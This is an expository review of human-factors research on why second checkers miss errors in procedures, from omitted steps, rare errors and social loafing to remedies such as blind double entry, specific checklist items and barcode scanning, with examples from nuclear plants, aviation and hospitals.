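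If the performer skipped step 10 and left its line blank, anyone who compares the record with the procedure will see the gap. The comparison is quick and doesn't require going near the pump. But if the performer signed all ten lines at the end of the job, the record matches the procedure, and someone has to look at the switch to find the missed step.

If a procedure's author forgets the tenth step, a performer can follow the other nine perfectly and a checker can verify each one without either noticing the omission. Someone has to compare the procedure with its purpose to find the missing step. For example, if the pump must be able to start automatically after the job, someone has to notice that none of the nine steps makes that possible. This problem occurred at San Onofre in 1984, when the supervisor left the spray valves off the marked-up checklist.

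The checker may also sign for step 10 without looking at the switch. If the performer forgot the step, a third person or a later test can find the error by comparing the pump's physical state with the correct one. But if the performer did the step, the pump will be in the correct state, and nothing about it will show that the check was incomplete.

| What happened | Record against procedure | Procedure against purpose | End state against required state |
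|---|---|---|---|
| Performer skipped step 10 and left the line blank | Reveals it | Does not | Reveals it |
| Performer skipped step 10 but signed for it | Does not | Does not | Reveals it |
| Procedure has no step 10 | Does not | Reveals it | Reveals it only if the required state comes from another source |
| Checker signed without looking, switch on manual | Does not | Does not | Reveals the wrong setting |
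| Checker signed without looking, switch on automatic | Does not | Does not | Does not |

The physical comparison catches the most, but how well it works depends on where the list of required states comes from. If an engineer derives the list from a procedure that lacks step 10, the list will probably lack the switch too, whereas a list based on the pump's design would include it.

Some steps also leave no trace in the finished work. A checker can't tell from the valves whether the performer emptied the casing at step 4. To verify such steps, someone has to watch the work, or the performer has to record a result they could get only by doing the step, such as the volume drained.

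### Do checkers catch fewer omissions than commissions?

If the mechanism is right, people will catch a smaller share of omitted steps than of wrong actions, at least when they work without a list. Little direct evidence exists on whether they do.

Alexander expected pilots to notice most of their own wrong actions but to need someone else to notice their omissions. In an omission, she reasoned, the pilot has taken no action and so is unlikely to watch for its effects. Her reports gave the following breakdown where the person who noticed the error was known:

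| Who noticed the error | Omissions (90) | Commissions (128) |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot who made it | 24% | 18% |
| The other pilot | 18% | 23% |
| Air traffic control | 52% | 57% |
| Other ground staff | 6% | 2% |

The differences were not statistically significant, and pilots noticed slightly more of their own omissions than the prediction implied. For the other pilot, whose role is closest to a checker's, the figures are compatible with a rate of noticing omissions anywhere from 16 percentage points lower to 6 points higher.

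These figures cannot settle the question, because the database contains only errors that someone noticed. Suppose pilots made 100 errors of each type, and someone noticed 30 of the omissions and 90 of the commissions. If the other pilot noticed a fifth of the detected errors in each group, a table like Alexander's would show no difference, although the true detection rates were 30% and 90%. Crews also file many reports to gain immunity after a controller has seen them break a rule, which helps explain why controllers appear so often.

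Alexander also recorded how crews noticed their errors. They noticed 19 of 38 omissions and 15 of 52 commissions through a routine check. They noticed 6 of the omissions and 17 of the commissions from an outcome of the action other than a change in the aircraft's behaviour. The overall pattern of detection did not differ significantly between omissions and commissions, but the direction of the difference fits the mechanism, since a routine check prompts a pilot to look even when nothing seems wrong.

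Older research mostly examined whether people notice their own errors. According to Alexander, Allwood asked 16 people in 1984 to think aloud while solving two statistics problems. They noticed 69% of all their errors. The rate was 87% for errors in carrying out a calculation and 52% for errors in choosing a method. If the shares Alexander gives for each type are shares of all errors, participants noticed only about a quarter of the other errors, and skipped steps made up more than half of that group. This is the clearest sign in the older studies that people notice skipped steps less often than other errors, but it is a rough estimate for a group that also includes other kinds of error.

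Other studies cannot show whether omissions are harder to notice than other errors. In Rizzo and colleagues' experiments with a computer database, 16 people noticed 1,097 of their 1,277 errors, but Alexander's summary combines forgotten actions with slips. In Barker's 1962 hospital study, an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, 37% of them omissions. Barker concluded that nurses were particularly likely to miss omissions and errors of timing, but the nurses noticed none of the 93 errors, so the study cannot support that comparison.

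Dismukes and Berman's airline observations are more useful because they include deviations that the crew never corrected. Most errors with the autopilot panel were corrected, but almost no omitted verifications were, though pilots may have noticed some of those and let them pass as harmless. Most failures to start a checklist were also corrected. Both pilots expect a checklist at a particular point in the flight, so its absence may be easy to notice.

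The best-supported part of the explanation is that people fail to think of things that are missing from a list. This plausibly makes checkers miss more omissions than errors of commission, but that is largely untested. No trial appears to have planted omissions and comparable errors of commission in the same procedure and measured how many of each a second person caught.

A good test would also vary how the checkers work. A switch in the manual position looks the same whether the performer forgot to turn it or turned it the wrong way, so a checker who compares every item with a complete list should catch both errors equally often. If failed recall is the cause, checkers should miss far more omitted steps than wrongly performed ones only when they work from memory or look for things that seem wrong. If the gap persisted when checkers followed a complete list item by item, something other than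 recall would have to explain it.

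## Why do attention and effort fall when people check?

Even with a complete checklist, a checker has to look carefully enough to notice when an item is wrong. People may look less carefully when the work goes on for long, errors are rare, they already know the expected answer, or someone else shares the job. In nearly all the experiments on these causes, people searched images or monitored automated equipment, so applying the results to someone who verifies a procedure step by step is an inference.

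### Time on task

For *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps as the session went on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It may happen because constant watching is tiring, or because attention drifts when almost nothing happens.

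Mackworth's volunteers had to catch a brief signal and couldn't go back to it. A checker usually works at her own pace, and a valve in the wrong position will still be in that position when she gets to it. Experiments with this kind of self-paced work show much less decline in attention.

In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), students searched images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults for about 90 minutes. They spent about 19 seconds on each board in the first quarter and 11 seconds in the last. But those who worked alone found about 80% of the defects overall, and 85% of five defects in the last quarter that the researchers examined separately. Five defects are too few to rule out a small decline in detection, but there is no sign of a large one.

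The psychologist Dietlind Cymek led that study and several others on shared checking at the Technical University of Berlin. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes two experiments in which people searched 320 simulated mammograms for a letter E hidden in visual noise. In the first, the average time per image fell from 8.8 to 6.9 seconds over about an hour, but the number of targets people found did not fall significantly. In the second, people who worked without seeing anyone else's marks found about 11% fewer targets in the last quarter than in the average earlier quarter. Everyone saw the images in the same order, so the last ones may have been harder.

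*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, describes a 48-minute simulation of a chemical plant's control room in which people working alone checked the equipment slightly more often as time went on. The pharmacy checkers in Grasha's research caught the same share of planted errors however long they had been on shift. People get worse over time at passively watching for faint signals, but their performance seems to decline much less over an hour or so of active checking. The Berlin experiments don't show what happens over a whole shift.

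### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 by varying how often a target appeared in a visual search task. Later researchers found it in newly trained airport screeners and in specialists reading mammograms. Cymek notes that only three to five of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it.

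People who rarely find anything may stop searching sooner. They may also want stronger evidence before they report something. Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, shows how much difference the second habit could make. Suppose each step gives the checker an impression of how wrong it looks. The impressions average 0 for correct steps and d for wrong ones, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. She reports a step if its impression exceeds a threshold. If a share p of the steps are wrong, and she wants to make as few wrong judgements as possible, her best threshold is

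d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d

The rarer the errors, the higher the threshold and the more errors she misses:

| Share of steps that are wrong | Miss rate when errors are hard to see (d = 2) | Miss rate when errors are easy to see (d = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 53.9% | 7.3% |
| 2% | 82.8% | 15.2% |
| 0.3% | 97.1% | 29.2% |

The checker can tell correct steps from incorrect ones equally well in every row of a column. She misses more errors when almost every step is correct only because a suspicious impression is then more likely to be a false alarm.

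These figures describe an ideal checker who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad, which she shouldn't in safety work. If 0.3% of steps are wrong, she should return to the threshold of d/2 once a miss is about 332 times as bad as a false alarm. Only experiments can show how far real checkers raise their threshold.

Stopping early may matter less in procedures than in searches. A person searching an image decides when to stop, whereas a checklist directs the checker to every item, although she can still just glance at each one. Even in searches, people often miss things in places they have examined. In the first mammogram experiment, participants working alone had to move the mouse over an area to see it clearly. They uncovered 89% of each image but found only 40% of the targets. If the targets were spread evenly, the areas they never uncovered account for at most about a fifth of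 the misses.

The table also suggests that the rarity of errors should matter less when the evidence is clear. A valve wheel that won't turn is hard to mistake for one that will, so a checker who physically tests each valve may catch errors almost as reliably when they are rare. Rarity may reduce detection much more when someone is judging whether a treatment plan looks reasonable. Both predictions are inferences from the model.

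### Expectation and seniority

A checker who already knows the answer may see what she expects. In *Improving Human Reliability On Checking*, Nakata illustrates this with a sentence that most people can read easily even though its letters are scrambled. He argues that checkers likewise treat something nearly correct as correct.

Masuda, Nakamura and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of independent double check on prevention of human error*, tested the effect of seeing an earlier result. They had 209 students search 12 screens, each with 160 Japanese characters, for four target characters. Six screens contained 12 targets each and the others contained none. Some students searched the screens once, some searched them twice, and others searched them once before a second student did. For the second search, the program either left the earlier marks in red or erased them.

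All four kinds of double search left fewer missed targets than a single search. Erasing the marks from the first search reduced misses when students rechecked their own work, but Masuda and colleagues report no significant benefit when a different student did the second search. The experiment is therefore better evidence for hiding people's own earlier answers from them than for hiding a colleague's. Students who could see their own marks finished their second search faster than students who searched only once.

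The explanation is uncertain. Masuda and colleagues could not tell whether the red marks made people less careful or drew their eyes towards targets they had already found. They also describe a 2010 hospital study by White and colleagues, in which a checklist redesigned to keep the two checks independent did not improve detection on the redesigned items. That study also changed other parts of the checklist, so it is weak evidence about independence.

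Cymek cites one mammography comparison in which second radiologists who did not know the first reading found marginally more cancers than those who did, with slightly more false alarms. The threshold model would predict this if knowing that a colleague found nothing makes people want stronger evidence.

A senior performer could have the same effect. If the checker believes that her boss makes an error on one step in 1,000 and a trainee on one in 100, she has reason to want more evidence before questioning the boss. She would then catch a smaller share of the boss's errors even if she looked equally hard. She may also notice an error and keep quiet. Watson and Sides found this reluctance among nuclear staff. Either explanation would fit the low rate at which first officers correct errors on airline flights.

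Cymek describes an experiment that tested the effect of a colleague's reputation, using ultrasound images of a copper component. The researchers told one group of second inspectors that a highly experienced colleague had inspected the images first, and told another group only that someone had. Both groups found equally many flaws. However, participants could see that the first inspector had found just 66% of the flaws, and this evidence of mistakes seems to have outweighed the colleague's reputation.

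The result may not apply to a boss, who, unlike an experienced stranger, has power over the checker's career. Checkers in a well-run plant also seldom see a colleague make a mistake, so they have little reason to revise a high opinion of that colleague.

### Shared responsibility

In an experiment published in 1913, Maximilien Ringelmann had men pull on a rope alone and in groups. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* recounts that the larger the group, the further it fell short of the sum of its members' individual pulls. Some of that loss may come from poor coordination, but later experiments found that social loafing, or reduced effort in groups, also contributes. People loaf more when nobody can identify their contribution, when a partner performs well and when their work duplicates someone else's. The last two conditions usually apply to a second check, which repeats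 the work of a performer who is nearly always right.

In the 2016 control-room simulation, 36 participants did arithmetic, exchanged coolant and monitored an automated system that made 144 decisions. They could verify each decision by opening two readings. Some participants believed they alone were responsible for monitoring the system, while others believed a partner was monitoring it too and that the researchers would judge only the pair's combined result.

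People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 decisions on average, compared with 85 for people who thought they had a partner. A pair together covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. Two people who each checked as often as a person alone, and who chose independently which decisions to check, would have covered about 137. So loafing seems to have removed roughly half the expected gain. The automation never failed during the session, so the experiment could measure how often people checked but not how many errors they caught.

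Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) included failures for participants to find. People who shared the monitoring and expected to get only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair's combined result was no better than one person's.

A 25% loss does not always cancel the benefit of a second person. If one person alone catches 80% of failures and each member of a pair catches 60%, two independent people would still catch 84%. With the same loss, an independent second person adds nothing on average only if someone working alone would catch about 89%. So either people working alone did very well in this experiment, or the two partners tended to miss the same failures.

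In the same study, loafing disappeared when participants expected feedback on their own performance, and pairs then did better than individuals. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, an earlier experiment with the same kind of task, also found more cross-checking when people expected individual feedback.

#### Checking one after the other

The control-room partners worked at the same time, but most second checkers work after the performer. Cymek studied this sequential arrangement with the simulated mammograms. In the first experiment, neither inspector could see the other's marks. First inspectors found 50% of the targets, second inspectors found 46%, and people working alone found 40%, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance. Pairs found 71%, close to the 73% expected if the two inspectors' misses were unrelated. The computers were not actually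 connected, so partners could influence each other only through what they believed.

In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a first inspector. The marks were correct for three-quarters of the session and then stopped, leaving nine unmarked targets. Second inspectors spent 21% less time on each image than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. They also made far fewer false alarms than either group. This suggests they wanted stronger evidence before adding a mark, although shorter searches could also have reduced false alarms.

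First inspectors whose marks would go to a colleague spent 17% more time per image than people working alone, a difference just short of statistical significance. Expecting someone to see their work may have made them more careful. The early-career nurses in the 2026 trial, by contrast, detected fewer errors when they were the first of two checkers. The two tasks differ in many ways that could explain this, including that the nurses worked with a real colleague and looked for several kinds of medication error.

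In the circuit-board experiment, one group believed that a robot arm had already inspected the boards. The robot's marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session, but it then missed five defects. People following the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, compared with 4.2 for people working alone, but both groups searched for about as long and uncovered about the same area. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people following the robot looked at the defects without noticing them.

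That result is less secure than it sounds. The experiment tested 42 students, and its reported p value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. The rarity of defects could also explain the difference. Someone working alone had 96 defects to find during the session, whereas someone following the robot had only five that the robot had not already marked. The second mammogram experiment has the same problem. To separate the effect of rarity from that of following the robot, researchers could have people work alone on boards with only five defects.

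| Arrangement | Effort compared with working alone | Errors each person caught | Did two people do better than one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring together, team result only | Lower | 25% fewer | No |
| Monitoring together, individual feedback expected | Similar | Similar | Yes |
| Searching in turn, marks hidden | Similar | No significant difference | Yes, 71% against 40% |
| Searching in turn, marks visible | No significant difference for either inspector | No significant difference | Yes, 67% against 36% |
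| Searching after a robot, marks visible | Similar | 3.3 of 5, against 4.2 alone | Not measured |

The percentages for visible marks cover only the last quarter of the session.

Sharing a task does not always lead to loafing. People did not loaf when they expected individual feedback on their monitoring, or in the mammogram search with hidden marks. But the control-room partners loafed even though they could not see each other's findings, so hiding results does not always prevent it. Loafing also depends on how good the partner seems. In a document-checking study that Cymek summarises, second readers spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one.

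Competing tasks may matter too. In an earlier chemical-plant simulation, second checkers who saw a reliable partner's results cut their effort sharply while handling three tasks at once. In the mammogram experiment, second checkers had only one task and did not check significantly less than people working alone. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so workload is only a plausible explanation.

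### Adding a third or fourth checker

Adding checkers can make a crew less reliable if people loaf when others are also checking. If checkers didn't influence one another, each extra one would catch some of the remaining errors. The political scientist Scott Sagan calculated an example, reported by Cymek and colleagues, in which each new person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. Two or three people do better than one, but a larger crew eventually does worse.

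A similar calculation starts with one checker who catches 80% of errors and takes 15 percentage points off everyone's detection rate for each person added:

| Number of checkers | Each one catches | Together they catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 65% | 87.8% |
| 3 | 50% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 35% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 20% | 67.2% |

The result depends on the assumption that effort keeps falling as the group grows. If each person's detection rate dropped to 65% with the second checker and then stayed there, three checkers would catch 95.7% of errors.

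In *The Validity of Human Defense-in Depths*, Shimakura and Tanaka (2003) tested larger groups in the laboratory. According to Masuda and colleagues, participants in one task checked envelopes for misprinted postcodes, addresses and names. When everyone made the same check, groups of three or more detected a smaller share of errors than pairs. In another task, participants sorted plastic bottles, and each checker examined something different, such as the label, size or count. Detection in this task rose with the number of checkers.

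A third person cannot undo what the first two have caught, as long as any one checker can report an error. If a group of three really does worse than a pair, the first two must have become less careful. But the psychologist Masayoshi Shigemori pointed out that Shimakura and Tanaka had not measured individual detection rates or done statistical tests, so the drop could be due to chance. In his own 2012 proofreading experiment, he found loafing in all three positions of a triple check, including the first.

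The evidence on third and fourth checkers is too limited to set a maximum number, but it gives reason to doubt that each added signature on the same check helps as much as the last, especially when the checkers know about each other. Giving the extra person something different to check would remove the duplication that encourages loafing, and could also catch errors that the others find hard to detect.

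### Long procedures in which nearly every step is correct

In the earlier 200-step example, the performer makes an error on 0.3% of steps, or one in 333. A checker who catches 70% of the errors finds one about every 476 steps. If her detection rate falls to 35%, she finds one about every 952 steps, or about once every five procedures.

A checker usually learns only about the errors she catches, so the more she misses, the more reliable the performer seems. That could make her expect the next step to be correct and further raise her threshold for reporting an error. Nobody has shown that this cycle occurs in step-by-step verification, but it follows from the prevalence effect if checkers judge how common errors are by how often they find one.

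The paperwork may contribute to the decline. Nakata argues that a long list of yes-or-no questions encourages what he calls "Yes Bias", because in ordinary work nearly every answer is yes. He offers no measurements, but the explanation fits the threshold model. The checker also knows what answer to expect when she sees the performer's signature beside each blank box, and if a functional test is scheduled for the next day, she has a reason to leave some of the work to others.

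These causes may need different remedies. A checker who expects someone to measure her performance may look harder at each item, as people did in the monitoring experiments. But she will still find almost no errors, and her threshold for calling something an error may stay high. Hiding the performer's entries from her removes one source of expectation, but she still knows from experience that they are nearly always right.

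The laboratory tasks may exaggerate the problem, because people in the control-room experiments could decide not to open the readings, whereas a checker who has to turn every valve wheel can skip one only by breaking the rules. The tasks may also understate it, because participants worked for only an hour or two and knew that researchers were watching. A plant operator may verify the same valves for years without finding one in the wrong position, and experiments this short cannot show how that affects attention.

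## Which changes to a check raise detection?

Two changes have produced large gains in tests with known errors. One is to tell the checker exactly what to look at. The other is to have someone produce the result again without seeing the first version, and let a computer compare the two. The evidence for most other common advice is weaker or less direct. Each change also deals with only some of the reasons people miss errors:

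| Change | Cause of misses it addresses | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A specific item for each thing to check | The checker doesn't think to look | Errors nobody wrote an item for |
| Producing the result again, blind | The checker sees the expected answer | Errors in the source that both people use |
| Fewer checks | Haste and routine | Errors in work that nobody now checks |
| Comparison by machine | Lapses of attention, rarity of errors | Wrong data that agree with each other |
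| One accountable checker | Social loafing | Errors the checker cannot recognise |
| Checking later and elsewhere | Influence from watching the performer | Misunderstandings that both people share |
| Inspecting the finished work | Records that don't match the work | Steps that leave no trace |
| Splitting a long check | Work that later steps hide, haste | Faults in how the portions fit together |

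### Specific checklist items

The most direct test of checklist wording is a 2010 simulation by White and colleagues, which ISMP cites as evidence on double-checking. Ten nurses from an outpatient chemotherapy unit checked infusion pumps that a colleague, played by an actor, had programmed. Each nurse checked seven pumps with the unit's existing checklist and seven with a revised one, and half the nurses used the existing one first. They also had their own patients to look after, and the actors kept interrupting them.

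The revised list added an item for the nurse to compare the name and record number on the patient's armband with the medication label. Its first six items followed the order of the pump's screens, so that the nurse would read the pump before looking at the prescription. It also had a general reminder to stop and ask, "does this order make sense to you?"

| Planted error | Existing list | Revised list |
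|---|---|---|
| Pump programmed wrongly | 54 of 60 (90%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Wrong patient | 3 of 20 (15%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Label does not match the order | 9 of 20 (45%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Order clinically wrong | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Only the difference for wrong-patient errors was statistically significant. The original paper gave totals of 49 and 71 errors caught out of 130, which do not match these counts. A later correction withdrew the totals and changed the first pump figure from 51 to 54. According to the correction, the paper's overall detection rates, 38% and 55%, are equal-weight averages of the rates for the four types of error. If every planted error counts equally, the nurses caught 51% with the existing list and 58% with the revised one. This gain is smaller because nearly half the errors were in pump programming, where the revised list did slightly worse.

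The old checklist told nurses at the top of the form to check the label against the armband, but they did not routinely do it. The change that raised detection from 15% to 80% was therefore mostly to move this instruction into the sequence of items the nurse had to complete. Although she then had to go to the bedside, the whole check took an average of 1 minute 55 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 16 seconds before, a difference that could be due to chance.

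The general reminder made no measurable difference. To catch a clinically wrong order, nurses had to compare it with what they knew about chemotherapy for that particular patient, and none of them caught one with either list. With 30 chances, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 10%. Nurses do sometimes find such problems in real work. In 690 observed chemotherapy double-checks, they detected 28 inconsistencies, half of them by drawing on their own knowledge.

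Some questions of judgement can be made into specific items. ISMP describes a hospital that might find several people recalculating a patient's body surface area while nobody verifies that the drug is due on that day of the treatment cycle. If an item required the checker to compare the cycle and day with the treatment protocol, part of "does this make sense?" would become a specific comparison. ISMP's double-check template has up to 24 questions, and several are still broad, such as whether the dose is appropriate for the patient. White's results give little reason to expect such a question to work by itself.

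The simulation was small, and the nurses faced 13 planted errors on every seven pumps. Errors are much rarer on a ward, where people could also start ticking a specific checklist item without looking. Even in the simulation, nurses missed a fifth of the wrong-patient errors when the checklist included the specific item.

### Producing the result again

White and colleagues expected the new order of items to improve detection of pump errors, because nurses would copy down the pump's settings before they knew what the settings should be. Detection did not improve. The researchers concluded that the new order had only delayed the effect of expectation until the nurse compared her copied values with the prescription and saw what she expected to see. There was also little room for improvement, because nurses detected 90% of the errors with the existing list.

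In data entry, a computer can make that final comparison. Someone types in a paper form, someone types it in again without seeing the first version, and the computer lists the differences. Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues (2003), in *A comparison of error detection rates between the reading aloud method*, compared this double entry with a method common in Japan, in which one operator reads the typed data aloud while another follows along on the original form. In their 560 forms from a kidney transplant register, the first typing had errors in 358 of 104,720 fields, or 0.34%, close to the 0.3% error rate in the earlier 200-step example. The last column below applies their detection rates to that example.

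| Method | Who did it | Errors caught | 200-step runs with a residual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind re-entry | A different operator | 88.3% | 6.8% |
| Blind re-entry | The same operator | 69.0% | 17.0% |
| Reading aloud | A different operator | 59.5% | 21.6% |
| Reading aloud | The same operator | 39.9% | 30.3% |

Re-entering the data instead of reading it aloud raised detection by about 29 percentage points, and using a different person raised it by about 19. Each gain held with or without the other change. An operator who retyped her own work blind caught more errors than a different operator who read aloud. Double entry took 74.8 hours, 29% more than the 57.9 hours for reading aloud.

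The 358 errors were real ones, so the count may leave out any that every method missed. That would make all four detection rates too high, but it should not change which method is best. Kawado's second operators missed 11.7% of the errors. This is within the range in a 1969 paper by Minton, cited by Nakata, in which 10% to 15% of typing errors remained after double entry.

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to enter 30 data sheets by double entry, by single entry, or by single entry followed by a visual check of their own typing. Visual checking left about 31 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than no check at all. Because of these errors, two-thirds of the students who checked visually got a wrong value for a standard measure of a questionnaire's reliability.

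Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, planted errors in 20 data sheets and asked 412 students to find and correct them. Students who read aloud alone were often more accurate than those who read aloud to a partner. Double entry was again the most accurate method, but students who used it still made some errors, all while resolving mismatches. They made the two versions agree instead of returning to the original sheet, and sometimes introduced errors into correct data. Barchard and colleagues suggest giving the mismatches to a new person. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, a systematic review, already includes an independent third person for this purpose in its definition of double entry.

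Blind repetition achieves less when the task is difficult. *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, by Tang, Wang and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in which 100 people extracted side-effect figures from published medical trials. For trials of drugs, they got something wrong in 64.65% of the studies, and cross-checking with a second extraction lowered this to 44.88%. For trials of other treatments, the rate fell from 59.90% to 39.54%. Two people who each get 65% of studies wrong will both get about 42% wrong even if their errors are unrelated. Tang and colleagues propose a third extraction, but better instructions or training for the first two people might remove more errors for less work.

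All of this evidence concerns people copying or extracting data. We can only infer that recalculating a drug dose or a pressure setting would improve error detection as much, compared with reading through a colleague's working. The same reason for the improvement should apply, because someone who has to produce a number cannot approve it at a glance. But if the patient's recorded weight is wrong, both dose calculations will be wrong in the same way.

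### Fewer checks, and checks by machine

If people check less often, they can spend longer on each check. Suppose 20 of every 100 doses account for 80% of the serious errors, and a ward that hurriedly checks all 100 catches 40% of the serious errors. If it checks only the riskiest 20, it will catch more serious errors overall as long as it finds more than half of those in the 20 doses. The ward would need to know in advance which doses are risky.

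The intensive care unit that Konwinski and colleagues studied went further and stopped requiring double-checks even for high-risk drugs. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don’t Do It Again* (2024), the study covered 37,968 doses and counted only reported medication errors, so it left out any that nobody noticed. Nurses averaged 9.7 minutes on a double-check and 1.94 on a single check, a difference of about 129 hours per 1,000 doses. Finding a second nurse took 2 to 32 minutes, with an average of 7.5. The computer stayed locked until that nurse signed, and the patient had to wait for the medicine.

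Patient Safety Solutions suspects that the unit could manage without the second nurse because computers already calculated doses and barcode scanners did much of the checking. If so, the result does not support removing double-checks from a ward without that equipment. Nurses could also still ask a colleague to check when in doubt. Support for single-checking among the unit's nurses rose from 59% to 94% over the study.

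With barcode scanning, the nurse scans the medicine and the patient's wristband, and a computer compares both with the order. ISMP considers this more reliable than a manual check for confirming the drug, dose and patient, although it cites no trial. It prefers a second person for catching infusion pump programming errors and mixed-up infusion lines.

White's results fit that division of labour. Nurses did well on pump settings but poorly on labels that didn't match the order and, unless the list prompted them, on patient identity. A scanner compares identity and labels every time, no matter how many correct doses came before. White and colleagues did not test a scanner, so this is an inference.

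Scanning does not catch errors in the order itself. Patient Safety Solutions describes a case in which a doctor ordered 100 units of insulin for a patient who needed 10. The nurse scanned the drug and the wristband, and the computer confirmed the patient, drug and dose. She gave the injection, then began to doubt the amount, tested the patient's blood sugar and treated him with glucose. Scanning would also miss a weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms. It also protects patients only where there is a scanner. At Vanderbilt, a nurse gave a patient a fatal dose of a muscle-paralysing drug in an area without one.

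Computers can also direct people to the entries most likely to be wrong. *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* compared random checks of questionnaires with checks of entries that an electronic filter had flagged as suspicious. For age, 11 of 416 flagged entries were real mistakes, against 1 of 800 chosen at random. For number of children, 12 of 223 flagged entries were mistakes, against 9 of 800 chosen at random. A third filter, for age at marriage, produced many false positives and no significant improvement.

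Someone checking flagged ages would find a mistake about once in 38 entries, versus once in 800 when checking at random. Flagging might also help people recognise the mistakes they come to, because people miss more errors when errors are rare (the prevalence effect). But the two figures don't show what share of all mistakes gets caught. A filter for implausible ages will miss a 35 typed as 36, which blind re-entry would probably catch.

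### One accountable checker

The usual remedy for social loafing is to hold one named person accountable. The closest evidence comes from people checking machines. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, sharing the task lowered detection only among participants who did not expect individual feedback. Applying this result to people checking colleagues is an inference.

The participants who kept up their effort expected to learn how well they had done. A double signature identifies two people, but neither of them learns from it what they missed, so hospitals and plants that name a checker without measuring the checker's work have copied only part of the arrangement that worked. Measuring that work takes extra work of its own, because someone has to establish how many errors there were to find.

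Adding a second checker may do little by itself. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies from aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search, and none found two people better than one. Most of the studies were of fair quality. The review shows that industries widely adopted two-person checks before anyone had good evidence for them. Second checks may still be useful, since Cymek's later mammogram experiments found a clear advantage for pairs working one after the other.

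### Questions, timing and place

Nakata recommends replacing yes-or-no questions with ones that a checker can't answer by guessing. "Is the light on?" becomes "How bright is it?" or "When did someone turn it on?" For the pump in the earlier example, the form would ask for the position of the outlet valve, and the checker would write 60% or 80%. The idea resembles blind re-entry, and the data-entry results offer some indirect support. Nakata says he presents no quantitative evidence for his methods, and he expects this method to take longer.

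He also advises against letting each step trigger its own check. If the performer forgets the step, nothing prompts the check. Workers at a Japanese food factory kept forgetting checks, so the factory began starting them on the hour. A fixed time prompts the check even if the performer forgot the step, although it may interrupt people at a bad moment.

His best example of assigning different roles comes from steam railways. Before entering a section of track, a train had to collect a token with a hole of a particular shape. The driver's assistant took the token and asked what shape the hole should be, and the driver answered from his timetable without seeing the token. The assistant only had to compare the answer with the token. This blind check takes seconds, but it works only when two sources hold the same information and someone keeps them separate.

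Kawado's results support having a different person do the check, but they don't show whether separating the check in time and place, as the Department of Energy recommends, further improves detection. When no colleague is available, ISMP considers it valuable for people to recheck their own work hours or days later. Any error remains in place during that delay, so a delayed check makes most sense when nobody has to rely on the equipment or the dose until the check is finished.

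Inspecting the finished work has a clearer logical advantage, because it can reveal a step that the performer signed for but never did. White's armband item did something similar by sending nurses from the paperwork to the patient. The item also reminded them to check identity at all, so the trial cannot separate the two effects. Inspection takes time for travel and access, and it depends on the required state being specified correctly. The insulin dose matched its order exactly, so comparing the two would not have revealed a problem.

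### Splitting a long check

Nakata reports the surgeon Atul Gawande's advice that a checklist should have no more than ten items. Software teams limit how much code a colleague reviews at once, and how fast, for similar reasons. Reviewers who take on less at a time may look more carefully and lose track less often. But a small change can contain more defects per line to begin with, so finding more defects per line does not necessarily mean that reviewers are catching a larger share of them. Reading speed is also hard to interpret, because people may read clean code quickly. Planting the same defects in large and small reviews, and assigning reviewers to them at random, would avoid both problems.

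The evidence on attention gives only modest support for splitting a check just because it is long, since people who actively searched or checked for about an hour showed little decline. A stronger reason is that some things are visible for only part of a job. For example, a checker can see a seal before a cover goes over it. Nakata recommends planned stopping points at which all work pauses and people check each other's part. Splitting a check adds waiting time, and someone may forget a portion or nobody may check how the portions fit together.

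*Enhancing patient safety in radiotherapy* describes a 16-item electronic checklist that a radiotherapy department used to review each patient's chart before the first treatment. At least one radiation therapist completed it for 98% of new treatments, and a second reviewed and signed it for 94%. Of seven therapists surveyed, four said it took them 5 to 10 minutes and one said 10 to 15. Two of the seven considered the workload excessive. These figures show that staff will complete a list of that length, but they do not include a detection rate.

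### A 40-item check, redesigned

Suppose the filter change on the emergency cooling pump is part of a larger overhaul. After the job, a second operator receives the performer's signed form and ticks yes or no beside 40 items. This example is invented, and the redesign uses ideas from data entry, hospitals and nuclear plants, so its benefits are inferred.

| Items on the present form | Change |
|---|---|
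| 6 on housekeeping, such as whether the work area is clean | Removed, because an error here cannot stop the pump from working |
| 6 on whether the form is complete | Automated: the electronic form will not accept a blank |
| 10 readings to compare with their limits | Automated: software compares them and flags any outside the limits |
| 4 on work that the cover will hide, such as the order in which the performer tightened the bolts | Split off: two people verify them together during the job |
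| 4 calculated settings | Made specific: the checker calculates each one without seeing the first result, and software compares the two |
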